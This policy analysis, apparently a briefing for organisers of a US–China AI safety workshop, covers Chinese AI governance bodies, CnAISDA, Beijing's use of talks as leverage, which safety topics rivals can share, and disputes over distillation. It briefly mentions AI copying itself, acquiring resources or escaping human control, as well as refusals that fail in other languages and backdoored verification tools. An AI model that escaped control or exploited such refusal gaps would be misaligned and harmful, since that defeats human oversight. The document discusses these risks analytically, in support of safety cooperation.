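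But the table makes these signs look more reliable than they are, because it includes only cases where policy changed. Security officials had pressed Commerce over Megaspeed since the autumn of 2025. A forecaster who treated every report of such pressure as a warning would have predicted a crackdown in most months of the following year and been right in only one. Seven cases, several of which involve the same Treasury secretary, are also far too few to estimate a probability.

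Dates are a better basis for planning because they show when a decision could come, even if they give little indication of what it will be. Lutnick has agreed to testify to the Senate, which asked him to appear on 10 December. Trump and Xi expect to meet in Miami a few days later. In January the trade truce expires, Democrats take control of Congress, and public comments on the chip rule close on the 19th. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who is due to chair the Banking Committee, has already demanded an explanation of why Commerce left loopholes open. Data centres that serve large Chinese customers have until about 17 February to get their licences. Organisers who were about to schedule a two-day workshop for late January could move it to March with little difficulty, and would then know the outcome of most of these events.

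## Why Beijing's response is hard to predict

Chinese ministries disagree about AI, as American departments do, but outsiders usually see only the result. When the US Commerce Department held up a blacklisting, the Treasury secretary complained about it on television. If a Chinese ministry held up an exchange on model testing, the foreign partner would probably hear only that the timing was inconvenient.

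### Who shapes the Chinese position

The Communist Party's leaders set the direction. Xi chairs the party commissions on foreign affairs and cyberspace, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi also sits on the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group of about two dozen people. Several ministries then work out what the leaders' priorities mean in practice. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, by the Carnegie Endowment scholar Matt Sheehan, describes how some of them divide the work.

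| Body | Role in AI policy | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | Sets priorities and approves talks with Washington | Speeches, study sessions, summit readouts |
| Foreign ministry | Leads AI diplomacy | Press briefings, signed agreements |
| Science ministry | Plans research and acts as the office of a party commission on science | Plans, ethical guidelines |
| Industry ministry | Promotes industrial uses and does technical work for regulators | Standards, some test results |
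| Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator | Writes most of the binding rules | Published rules |
| Ministry of State Security | Looks for spies and leaks | General warnings, almost nothing about single decisions |
| State-linked universities and think tanks | Advise officials and meet foreigners | Articles, talks, lists of participants |

This division of labour does not reliably predict who will attend talks. The foreign ministry leads on AI diplomacy, but China Daily reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng's trade team held the September 2026 talks. The ministry would not name the department responsible for the next session.

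Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts at least eight Chinese government bodies with a stake in AI, including the army, and finds that none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. It makes much the same criticism of Washington. An American official who wants to compare testing methods therefore has no obvious counterpart in Beijing, and a Chinese official has the same problem in Washington.

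Outsiders can read what the party publishes but must infer what it means. In July 2024 a major party meeting promised a system for supervising AI *anquan*, a word that covers both "safety" and "security". The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A provincial official then wrote in the party's main newspaper that building this system required research on "frontier safety technology". Some analysts took the promise as a sign that the leaders were worried about advanced AI. They may have been right, but a government that wanted tighter censorship could also have promised to supervise AI *anquan*.

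### How CnAISDA came about

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is probably the best-documented case of Chinese experts influencing how their country deals with foreigners on AI. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese articles and party documents.

Some researchers trace Chinese interest in an AI safety institute to a small group of scientists who began to worry about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s. In May 2023 several leading Chinese academics signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At the Bletchley summit that November, Britain and the United States announced government institutes to study and test advanced models. Some of the Chinese experts then wanted an institute of their own.

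The best-known of them were well connected. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field. Xi has written him a public letter of praise. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has briefed the UN Security Council on AI.

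The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute surfaced publicly in June 2024, when Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference said they would welcome one. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up their own bodies, and websites appeared that were presented as the national institute's. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Months passed without an announcement, and then CnAISDA appeared in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit.

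It is a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose among the rivals. The members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two institutes under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues were surprised that one of the institutes was the China Center for Information Industry Development, which has done little on AI. They suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industry alongside the safety experts.

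CnAISDA mainly represents China in discussions with foreign institutes. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it largely because it wanted to take part in them. An outward-facing body also suited leaders who wanted economic growth from AI, because it placed no new requirements on Chinese companies. The association's English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order. In mid-2025 its website was only in English.

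At that time the association had no apparent staff, research teams or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Some CnAISDA members test models themselves, but the association does not, and it has no known power to make a company hand over a model. Fu says it has government support. Despite their interviews, Singer and colleagues could not establish which department provided it, though they thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency.

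A Western institute that reached an understanding with CnAISDA would have the agreement of very well-connected experts, but it would still need a ministry to act on that agreement.

### Evidence that officials worry about losing control

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the most detailed official document on the subject. The first version, from September 2024, listed the possibility of AI one day copying itself, acquiring resources and competing with humans for control. Version 2.0, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. The World Internet Conference report cites it among the documents in which China addresses "the risks of technological loss of control".

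The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it does not automatically face a penalty. But its main readers are Chinese developers and regulators, so it is harder to dismiss as a performance for foreigners. Officials have also kept working on it, and *China AI Policy*, zh-ai-community's index of official documents, lists a version 3.0 dated 14 September 2026.

Ten days later Xi told Trump at the White House that their countries should "maintain human control over AI technologies", according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted this with a post in which Trump said he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Xi conceded nothing by saying this, and he looked more responsible than Trump.

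However, the phrase is older than this rivalry over who looks responsible. In 2021 the science ministry published ethical guidelines in which a committee chaired by Xue called for keeping AI under human control. The official summary of a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and an emergency response system. Xi (2026) repeated nearly the same list in Shanghai 15 months later, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*. Chinese officials take such lists seriously because the lists show which proposals are safe to make. The repetition is weaker evidence that anyone has built the emergency response system.

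"Control" can also mean something narrower than Western safety researchers might hope. China's 2023 rules on generative AI required safety assessments, but these focused mainly on politically sensitive content. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that the party treats artificial general intelligence as a top priority and would bind the resulting models to its system of government. If he is right, the leaders are not worried enough to stop pursuing it, but they could still be worried, since a party so intent on control has an unusually strong reason to fear losing control of AI.

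### Evidence that Beijing wants influence

China has also used AI governance to win support from other countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. A year later, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* reported that by November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

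*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, listed 37 WAICO members soon after the signing. Sixteen were in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They included Russia and Iran, but not the United States, Britain or any EU country.

The organisation's three priorities are building AI skills and capacity, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN. Safety is one of its general aims, but testing advanced models is not one of the three priorities. SESEC compares the organisation with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and asks whether members will end up adopting Chinese standards.

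Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, sees a wider shift by China from supplying infrastructure and technical standards towards reshaping the norms and institutions of AI governance. The planning agency's programme for international cooperation fits this shift. Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) lists eight initiatives, of which one is about safety governance and most of the others are about data, computing power, skills and other help with using AI.

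In his July speech, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and promised 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning system. He also called for AI to remain under human control and, in the next sentence, opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar Chinese complaint about American chip controls. Readers could cite this passage as evidence of either concern about AI safety or opposition to those controls.

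Influence is a legitimate aim, and Western governments pursue it too. A health ministry in Zambia may want the training whatever Beijing hopes to gain from it. Still, the offers show that Beijing would have reasons to talk about AI governance even if no Chinese official had ever worried about losing control of a model.

### What would tell the two readings apart

Another speech by Xi about human control of AI would be weak evidence of Beijing's intentions, because he would probably give it whether or not he meant it. Actions that require Beijing to give up something it values would be better evidence, especially if they impress few foreigners.

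| Possible development | If officials fear losing control | If they mainly want influence |
|---|---|---|
| More speeches on human control | Likely | Likely |
| More members and training places for the new organisation | Possible | Very likely |
| A testing body with staff, money and power over Chinese companies | Likely in time | Unlikely |
| A leading Chinese model held back because it failed a test for dangerous abilities | Likely in time | Very unlikely |
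| A prompt warning to Washington about an embarrassing Chinese incident | Fairly likely | Unlikely |

China has taken a small step towards the third of these. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance that the industry ministry guides. The commitments are voluntary, and Singer and colleagues had yet to see CnAISDA's international work lead to rigorous testing requirements in China.

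Beijing's failure to take stronger steps is only moderate evidence that its concern about AI isn't real. Officials worried about AI may lose an argument to officials worried about growth, as happens in Washington. Singer and colleagues expect that a serious incident could quickly shift attention from innovation to risk, and what the government did in the following months would be better evidence of its concern than summits are.

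Both readings can also be true of different people. The experts behind CnAISDA seem sincerely worried, since some of them took up the subject long before it was useful to the state. The leaders probably regard loss of control as a real but secondary problem, and they have found that talking about it also improves China's standing. A Western government could work with both groups, provided it does not expect Beijing to make large sacrifices for safety alone.

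### Talks as leverage

Beijing sometimes stops talks that Washington wants in order to protest something else, usually Taiwan. Beijing gives up little by using issue linkage as a penalty in this way, and the move is highly visible and easy to reverse. It hurts most when the other side values the talks more.

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Within days China cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States and suspended cooperation on five other subjects, including climate change and drug control. One set of talks was about preventing accidents between the two countries' ships and aircraft, and China cancelled it while the Chinese military was holding large exercises around Taiwan.

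The 2024 case involved nuclear arms control. China and the United States had held a formal dialogue on the subject in November 2023, their first in almost five years. On 17 July 2024 China announced that it would not hold another round for now (Liang, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, 2024). The foreign ministry blamed American arms sales to Taiwan and said that responsibility "fully lies with the US" (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024).

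After China decided to suspend arms control talks, the State Department said it was following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control during other disputes with the United States (AFP, *US regrets China decision to suspend arms talks*, 2024). American officials tend to think that talks about avoiding disaster should continue despite such disputes. Chinese officials can see the same talks as making it safer for the United States to take more risks near China.

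| Talks | Stopped | Restarted | Gap | What restarted them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | August 2022 | Leaders agreed in November 2022 | 3 months | Biden–Xi meeting in Bali |
| Defence policy | August 2022 | January 2024 | 17 months | Biden–Xi meeting at Woodside |
| Military safety at sea | August 2022 | April 2024 | 20 months | The same meeting |
| Regional commanders | August 2022 | September 2024 | 25 months | The same meeting, and further negotiation |
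| Nuclear arms control | July 2024 | Unclear | At least 22 months without a clear restart | Trump said he discussed the subject in China in May 2026 |

The foreign ministry's choice of words did not predict the outcome, since all three "cancelled" military talks later resumed. Meetings between the presidents were a better guide, although the first of the talks took two months to resume after the Woodside meeting and the last took ten. One obstacle to military contact had also gone by then, because Xi had removed his defence minister, Li Shangfu, who was under American sanctions and had refused to meet his US counterpart while they remained.

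Taiwan may not have been the only reason China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the US in 2024. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, points to the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial talks. If China had already concluded that the consultations were useless, the arms sales gave it a convenient moment to leave. Similarly, when a Chinese host withdraws from a meeting after a political row, it is hard for a foreign partner to know whether the row was the cause or just an excuse.

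Washington does this too. In February 2023 it postponed the secretary of state's visit to Beijing after a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States.

A freeze does not stop all engagement. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons came only four months after China halted the arms-control talks, and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue survived the 2022 freeze.

Beijing could suspend the new AI dialogue next. In May 2026 Trump was holding back a package of arms for Taiwan, reportedly worth $14 billion, and called it "a very good negotiating chip", according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. If he approved such a package, Beijing would have an obvious occasion to suspend the dialogue. The 2022 list suggests that Beijing would not necessarily spare a channel for preventing accidents, so it could suspend the incident channel too.

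But the same team now negotiates AI and trade, and China wants the trade talks. It would lose more by walking out of those than it lost by abandoning the nuclear arms-control talks, which had been held only once. Beijing also kept to the Shenzhen meeting despite the new chip restrictions. The AI dialogue is probably safer than the arms-control talks were, at least while the trade truce lasts.

### What a Chinese expert can speak for

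A professor from Tsinghua is usually not an unofficial spokesman for the Chinese government. Western participants can easily treat him as one because university presidents in China are generally party officials and professors often advise the government. Scholars at China University of Political Science and Law have drafted an entire AI law with stronger rules for advanced systems, but the draft has no legal effect, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

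Some Chinese experts warn about AI in much stronger terms than their government does. Yao told a large Shanghai conference in 2024 that people had found a way to create a "new species" far more powerful than themselves, and that humanity would be eliminated if it did nothing. No Chinese leader has said anything close to this in public. The organisers still let him speak, which is some evidence that the authorities tolerate the view.

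Private remarks are even weaker evidence of policy because the Chinese experts who attend safety dialogues tend to be the ones who favour cooperation, and they know what their hosts hope to hear. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an American participant thinks a Chinese ministry is equally likely to support joint testing or be wary of it. Over dinner, a Chinese professor says the ministry is supportive. If she would say so 90 percent of the time when it is true and 70 percent of the time when the ministry is wary and she is only voicing a hope, the American's estimate of the chance that the ministry is supportive should rise from 50 to 56 percent (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7)).

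Specific, unwelcome news is stronger evidence. Suppose she says instead that the ministry has just told her to drop one exercise from the agenda. If she would say this 40 percent of the time when the ministry is wary and 5 percent of the time when it is supportive, the estimated probability that it is wary should rise from 50 to 89 percent (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05)). Such details are a good reason to keep meeting people who cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf.

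If several experts begin to avoid a subject they used to discuss freely, they have probably received a signal from above. Chinese experts also bring ideas home from abroad. The founders of CnAISDA spent more than a year adapting a British and American idea to Chinese politics, and a Western colleague who had kept in touch with them would have seen some of this long before the Paris summit.

None of this replaces official approval. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in October that an official dialogue matters because it brings a "green light from the top in China" (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). A professor who was reluctant to discuss model testing in August could point in October to Xi's agreement with Trump.

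### The Chinese host of the workshop

The Chinese university in the invented example would need several permissions for a two-day event on testing AI models. Which permissions it needs would depend on the university, the guests and the venue.

- The university's party committee and international office would have to accept the topic, the American partner and probably the guest list.
- The ministry that supervises the university might need to approve the event, particularly if it takes place in China.
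- In mainland China the US think tank would normally count as an overseas non-governmental organisation, so its Chinese partner would have to file the event with the police in advance.
- If the workshop took place in Singapore, the Chinese participants would need permission to travel.
- If they brought software or unpublished methods, they would have to check the rules on technology exports. On 16 October 2026 the government proposed changes to its list of controlled technologies and introduced interim registration for some exports, according to zh-ai-community.

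Other bodies could object even if they aren't listed on any form. The foreign ministry might prefer to keep model testing for the official dialogue, or a state security officer might dislike one of the guests. The host may never learn who objected, and if he does, he may not be free to tell the Americans.

The most likely causes of a late cancellation are political events unrelated to model testing. An arms sale to Taiwan or new US restrictions on the university or one of its partners could make a public event with Americans awkward overnight. Moving the workshop to March would suit Washington's calendar, but China's legislature normally opens its annual session on 5 March, when officials are busy and universities are more cautious than usual. The last week of March would be better.

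The organisers could ask the host early on which approval usually comes last, and wait for it before buying non-refundable tickets. They could also agree to exchange written test methods if the meeting falls through, as long as the host's permission covers that. If the host cancels a week beforehand and cites a scheduling conflict, the Americans will learn very little about whether he, his university or his government wants to work with them, though an offer of new dates would be a better sign.

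## Which AI safety topics rivals can discuss without giving away an advantage

Participants in an approved workshop still have to decide what they should say. A conversation about making AI safer can also help a rival build a stronger model or attack an existing one. How much it helps depends mostly on the topic and the level of detail.

### How a safety exchange can leak

A test result can reveal a model's weaknesses. If an American team tells its guests that a model refuses dangerous requests in English but not in some other language, it has also told them how to get around the refusals. The team could wait to share the result until it has fixed the problem, as software companies often do with security flaws.

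Safety research can also make a rival's models more capable. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The method can make a model both safer and more capable. Similarly, telling a model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks, which helps both testers who want to know the most a model can do and companies that want to sell a better one.

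Joint work may expose security practices. For example, a study of how AI-assisted hackers might attack a country's power grid could require detailed knowledge of that grid.

The last route is access to people and systems. A joint project may give a visitor a login, a shared computer or an unreleased model, and a malicious partner could misuse it or install a backdoor. Even without such access, each side would learn who on the other side has what expertise over two days of shared meals.

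Much of the knowledge involved is dual use, meaning it serves both harmless and harmful purposes. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives some biology laboratory protocols as an example.

An exchange gives away only what the other side could not easily have found elsewhere. American and Chinese scientists already publish together, and since 2017 China has been the most common foreign partner for American researchers who write about AI safety. Discussing a published paper therefore reveals little. But an expert who mentions which of ten published methods works could save a rival months of work.

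### Why verification and protocols look safest

Bucknall and colleagues assessed four risks of cooperation in each of four areas of technical work. Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software. Evaluations measure what a model can do or how safely it behaves.

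| Area | Advances AI abilities in general | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

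Protocols are the most suitable topic for rivals to discuss because writing a standard mostly means organising what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's models. The remaining danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes use standard-setting to favour their own technology. However, the paper considers Chinese misuse of the process the exception.

Verification is a good topic for rivals to discuss because they can agree beforehand exactly which facts to check. The paper compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so the country being observed knew how much detail the flights could capture. Similarly, confirming how much computing power a company used would probably not show anyone how to train a better model.

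Verification can create security risks of its own. Inspectors who count chips in a data centre could also learn how its owner protects it. A partner who helps design a verification tool could hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. The paper suggests developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. This would help most with software, which outsiders can examine more easily than chips.

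Evaluations are riskier because testers often need to draw out a model's best performance, using techniques that can also improve the model. A test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress. Shared infrastructure is riskier still, because a computer bought for safety research can train almost any model. But partners who share a machine are more likely to notice if one of them misuses it.

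These ratings are the judgements of 22 researchers, none at a Chinese institution, so they may miss what would worry officials in Beijing. Differences within an area are also probably larger than those between areas. For example, testing whether a model can break into a network may require many secrets, but testing whether it invents facts requires none. The paper makes this point too, and does not advise rivals to avoid evaluations altogether.

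A bigger limitation is that the paper did not compare the benefits of cooperation in each area. A topic can be safe to discuss because it hardly matters. A shared definition of an AI incident would be both safe to discuss and useful, since it would reveal almost nothing and the US–China incident channel still lacks one.

### Where the two countries' concerns overlap

A safe topic is also of little use if only one side cares about it. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. They read the documents in the original languages and left out international declarations to see what each country tells its own people.

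The paper found that the two countries' documents overlapped strongly on the risks of unreliable systems and of users knowing too little about the systems they are dealing with. Both countries' documents also supported using AI to improve safety and consulting a range of experts and companies. Overlap was moderate on bias, cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities and model testing. It was weak on privacy, legal liability and restrictions on inputs such as data and computing power.

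Chinese and American work on a safety topic can overlap moderately and still differ greatly in what it tests. A Chinese government think tank's safety test put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography, and checked whether a model produces forbidden text. In American documents, the question was how much more an AI system would help someone make a weapon than the internet already does. A model could pass either test and fail the other, so two delegations could agree to "test for chemical risks" while planning different tests.

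American documents also contained much more about AI that manipulates people, copies itself or escapes human control. That gap has probably narrowed since Siddiqui and colleagues gathered their documents in April 2024, because China's AI Safety Governance Framework listed loss of control as a risk five months later.

The American half of the comparison is more out of date. Of the 189 American passages in the study, 161 (85 percent) came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded. But Bessent's interest in testing models before release suggests that the Trump administration still holds at least one of the shared concerns.

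The study recommends different forums for different subjects. Governments would discuss how to test for abilities that threaten national security and how to keep advanced models away from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies would handle the reliability of ordinary commercial products. Track 2 groups would discuss newer ideas, such as registering powerful models or using AI to test other AI.

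Even a shared concern can be risky to discuss. Companies in both countries fear that someone will steal their models' weights, but a frank discussion of how to prevent theft would reveal how each side protects its own. Bucknall and colleagues suggest agreeing on general security standards while each company keeps its own measures confidential.

### What changed between the two Singapore documents

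Scientists from both countries have also jointly listed research priorities at meetings hosted by Singapore. Song and colleagues wrote the first Singapore Consensus in 2025, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated it after a second meeting. Both versions mark some topics as "areas of mutual interest", where even competitors could benefit from working together.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
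| Meeting | 26 April, more than 100 people from 11 countries | 18–19 May, more than 100 people from 13 countries |
| Chinese contributors | Mainly universities and research institutes | Also Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Ant Group and a think tank within the industry ministry |
| Areas of mutual interest | Risk thresholds, some work on dangerous capabilities, incident records, reviews of how companies manage risk | Risk thresholds, tests for dangerous capabilities, incident reporting, filters for training data, models anyone can download, hardware that confirms how chips are used, standards for AI agents |

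Rivals can discuss how to filter weapons instructions and child abuse material out of training data, because no developer gains from having that material. They can also discuss models that anyone can download, because these spread across borders and their developers cannot recall them. A third topic is special hardware that could let a government show it was keeping a promise without revealing its software.

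The test for calling a topic an area of mutual interest also changed between 2025 and 2026, from whether developers would gain from sharing widely to whether collaboration had "minimal downside risks". Work that passes the newer test could still be of little use to anyone.

The two documents also differ on dangerous-capability tests. Song and colleagues warned that methods for drawing out *more* dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. The matching passage in the 2026 document omits this warning and says better tests may be critical within months. The urgency is understandable, because Bengio and colleagues report that new models had raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. But a technique that gets such results from a model is also more valuable to an attacker than it was in 2025, so the older warning still seems right.

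The second document's other new emphasis is resilience, meaning society's ability to cope when prevention fails. This is a promising subject for rivals to discuss because a hospital that can keep working after a cyberattack threatens nobody, although a detailed account of its remaining weak points would be sensitive.

The Singapore documents, the ratings and the document comparison are less independent than they look. Both Singapore documents cite the ratings paper when they explain mutual interest. Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on all three, and Saad Siddiqui helped lead both the ratings paper and the comparison of Chinese and American documents. The agreement among these sources is evidence of what a well-connected group of safety researchers thinks, and perhaps not of much more. Neither Singapore document lists a contributor from a US federal agency.

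### Why distillation made access a security dispute

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, saves the answers and trains a second model to give similar ones. The developer doesn't need the first model's weights or training data. Companies often distil their own models because a smaller version is cheaper to run.

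The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission. An American company can keep its weights secret, but it sells the outputs, which are what a distiller needs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

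Companies can try to detect distillation or alter their models' outputs to make them poor training material. Song and colleagues found that existing techniques could not prevent distillation at scale without making the models perform much worse. Companies can also restrict access, but this affects safety research too. A Chinese researcher testing an American model's safeguards may need to send it thousands of unusual questions, which could look a lot like distillation to the company.

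### The House report of 20 November 2026

The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. It found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". It says major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide a user's location.

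The committees investigated for seven months. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and drew on a September advisory from three US security agencies. None of the three companies immediately responded to a request for comment, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026).

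This is good evidence about why Americans use Chinese models, which are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones. It is weaker evidence about distillation, because Airbnb has no special knowledge of how the developer trained the model it chose. The report's foreword attributes the charge about fraudulent accounts to "federal investigations", and the report has a classified annex, so outsiders cannot check everything the committees relied on.

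The committees' wording also varies. The release that accompanied the House Select Committee on China's report, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), says the investigation examined the "potential for unauthorized distillation". The report's foreword says Beijing is using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap.

Even proof that a Chinese company had distilled an American model would not show how much of its progress came from doing so. The best test would be to train a similar model without the American outputs and compare the two, which the company could do but a congressional committee could not.

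DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, in material published with a paper in *Nature*. It said it had not intentionally trained its base model on text generated by OpenAI's models, but that web pages in its training data contained many answers written by those models. This is plausible because such text is common online. But the statement is DeepSeek's own, covers only one model, and came before Anthropic's accusation about fraudulent accounts.

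The House report can support opposite conclusions about safety exchanges. It says an American developer found that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu was about as good at building complete cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download Zhipu's model, and the report says removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that Americans should not help such a company with anything, but Americans also have an unusually strong interest in Zhipu testing its next model properly before release. The sceptic has the better argument about techniques that improve a model's performance, while the case for talking is stronger for training-data filters and release decisions.

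### Five agenda items for the workshop

The organisers of the invented workshop could sort their proposed sessions by what each would give away.

| Agenda item | Sensitivity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defining a serious AI incident and what a report should contain | Very low | Participants can use published or invented cases, and nobody needs access to a model |
| Testing how reliably a downloadable model answers ordinary questions in Chinese and English | Low | Both sides already have the model, and the questions are harmless |
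| Showing that a reported test score is genuine | Low to moderate | A demonstration on a small model reveals little, but details of a company's own testing system could expose its security |
| Comparing published methods for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks | Moderate | The methods are public, but experts' comments on what works may not be |
| Drawing the strongest cyberattack performance out of an unreleased model | High | This could improve the model, reveal its weaknesses and give visitors access to it |

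The organisers should drop the last item. Of the rest, the session on cyberattack tests needs the most care, because it could easily drift from what a test measures to how to get a higher score. The organisers could ask speakers to submit their slides in advance and cite a public source for each method. They could also appoint a chair with enough technical knowledge to recognise a sensitive question and the authority to stop the discussion. A diplomat with no technical background might not recognise such a question until someone had answered it.

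The reliability test is probably the best use of a full afternoon. Each side would bring questions the other might not think of, and they could compare results on the spot. They should run the model on a computer that holds nothing else. No American should lend a guest an account for a model that its developer does not offer in China, because even if the reason were innocent, that would be hard to explain to a congressional investigator.

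## Laws and vetting that restrict people and organisations

Even when a meeting's agenda is harmless, some people may be legally barred from attending, and those who attend may face consequences later. Western officials can refuse someone a job, a visa or a licence because of links to China, usually without having to show that the links caused harm. Chinese officials have similar powers and explain their decisions even less.

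| Western rule | Who decides | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| US security clearance | The government, once an employer has sponsored the candidate | Close foreign relatives or friends, foreign money, long stays abroad |
| US visa screening | A consular officer, with advice from Washington | Links to an institution that helps China's military, or a sensitive field |
| British vetting of students and researchers | The Foreign Office | Nationality and a sensitive subject |
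| US Entity List | A committee led by the Commerce Department | Sending a listed organisation goods, software or unpublished technical knowledge covered by US export rules |
| US controls on sharing knowledge with foreign nationals | The Commerce Department | Showing controlled, unpublished technology to a foreign national, even inside the US |
| US foreign-agent registration | The Justice Department, and the courts in a dispute | Political, publicity or money-handling work for someone abroad |

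### Clearances, visas and student vetting

People can apply for a US security clearance only if a government department or contractor sponsors them. Candidates list their foreign relatives, close contacts, travel and financial interests. Investigators check the answers, and officials weigh them against 13 guidelines, one of which concerns foreign influence. Having a relative in China does not automatically disqualify a candidate. Officials consider how close the relationship is and whether someone could use it to put pressure on the candidate. They resolve doubts in the government's favour, so a refusal is not a finding of wrongdoing.

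Helen Toner, a strategy director at CSET, has suggested that a long stay in China, or close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, could make a security clearance harder to get. 80,000 Hours reports her view, and has also heard that merely visiting China might rule someone out of some Western government jobs. The claim about visits is hearsay, and the US government's Boren Awards are evidence against it, since they pay for language study by future federal employees and list China among their preferred destinations. The employer probably matters more than the country. 80,000 Hours expects someone who worked in China for a foreign news organisation to have less trouble than someone who worked for a body tied to the Chinese government.

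A single two-day workshop is unlikely to count as close contact, but a friendship that grew out of several workshops might. A participant who may later want a security clearance should therefore keep a record of whom she met and when.

US visa officers look at a Chinese visitor's past as well as the purpose of the trip. A proclamation Trump signed in May 2020, and Biden kept, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with past or present links to organisations that support China's "military-civil fusion strategy". The State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas in the first few months. It never published a full list of the organisations, so an applicant may not learn that her old university is on it until an officer refuses her a visa. The proclamation covers student and exchange visas, not the business visas people normally use for a short meeting, but officers can delay applications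 for those too while they make checks.

American policy on Chinese students has also fluctuated. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of some of them, including those in critical fields. Three months later Trump said 600,000 would be welcome.

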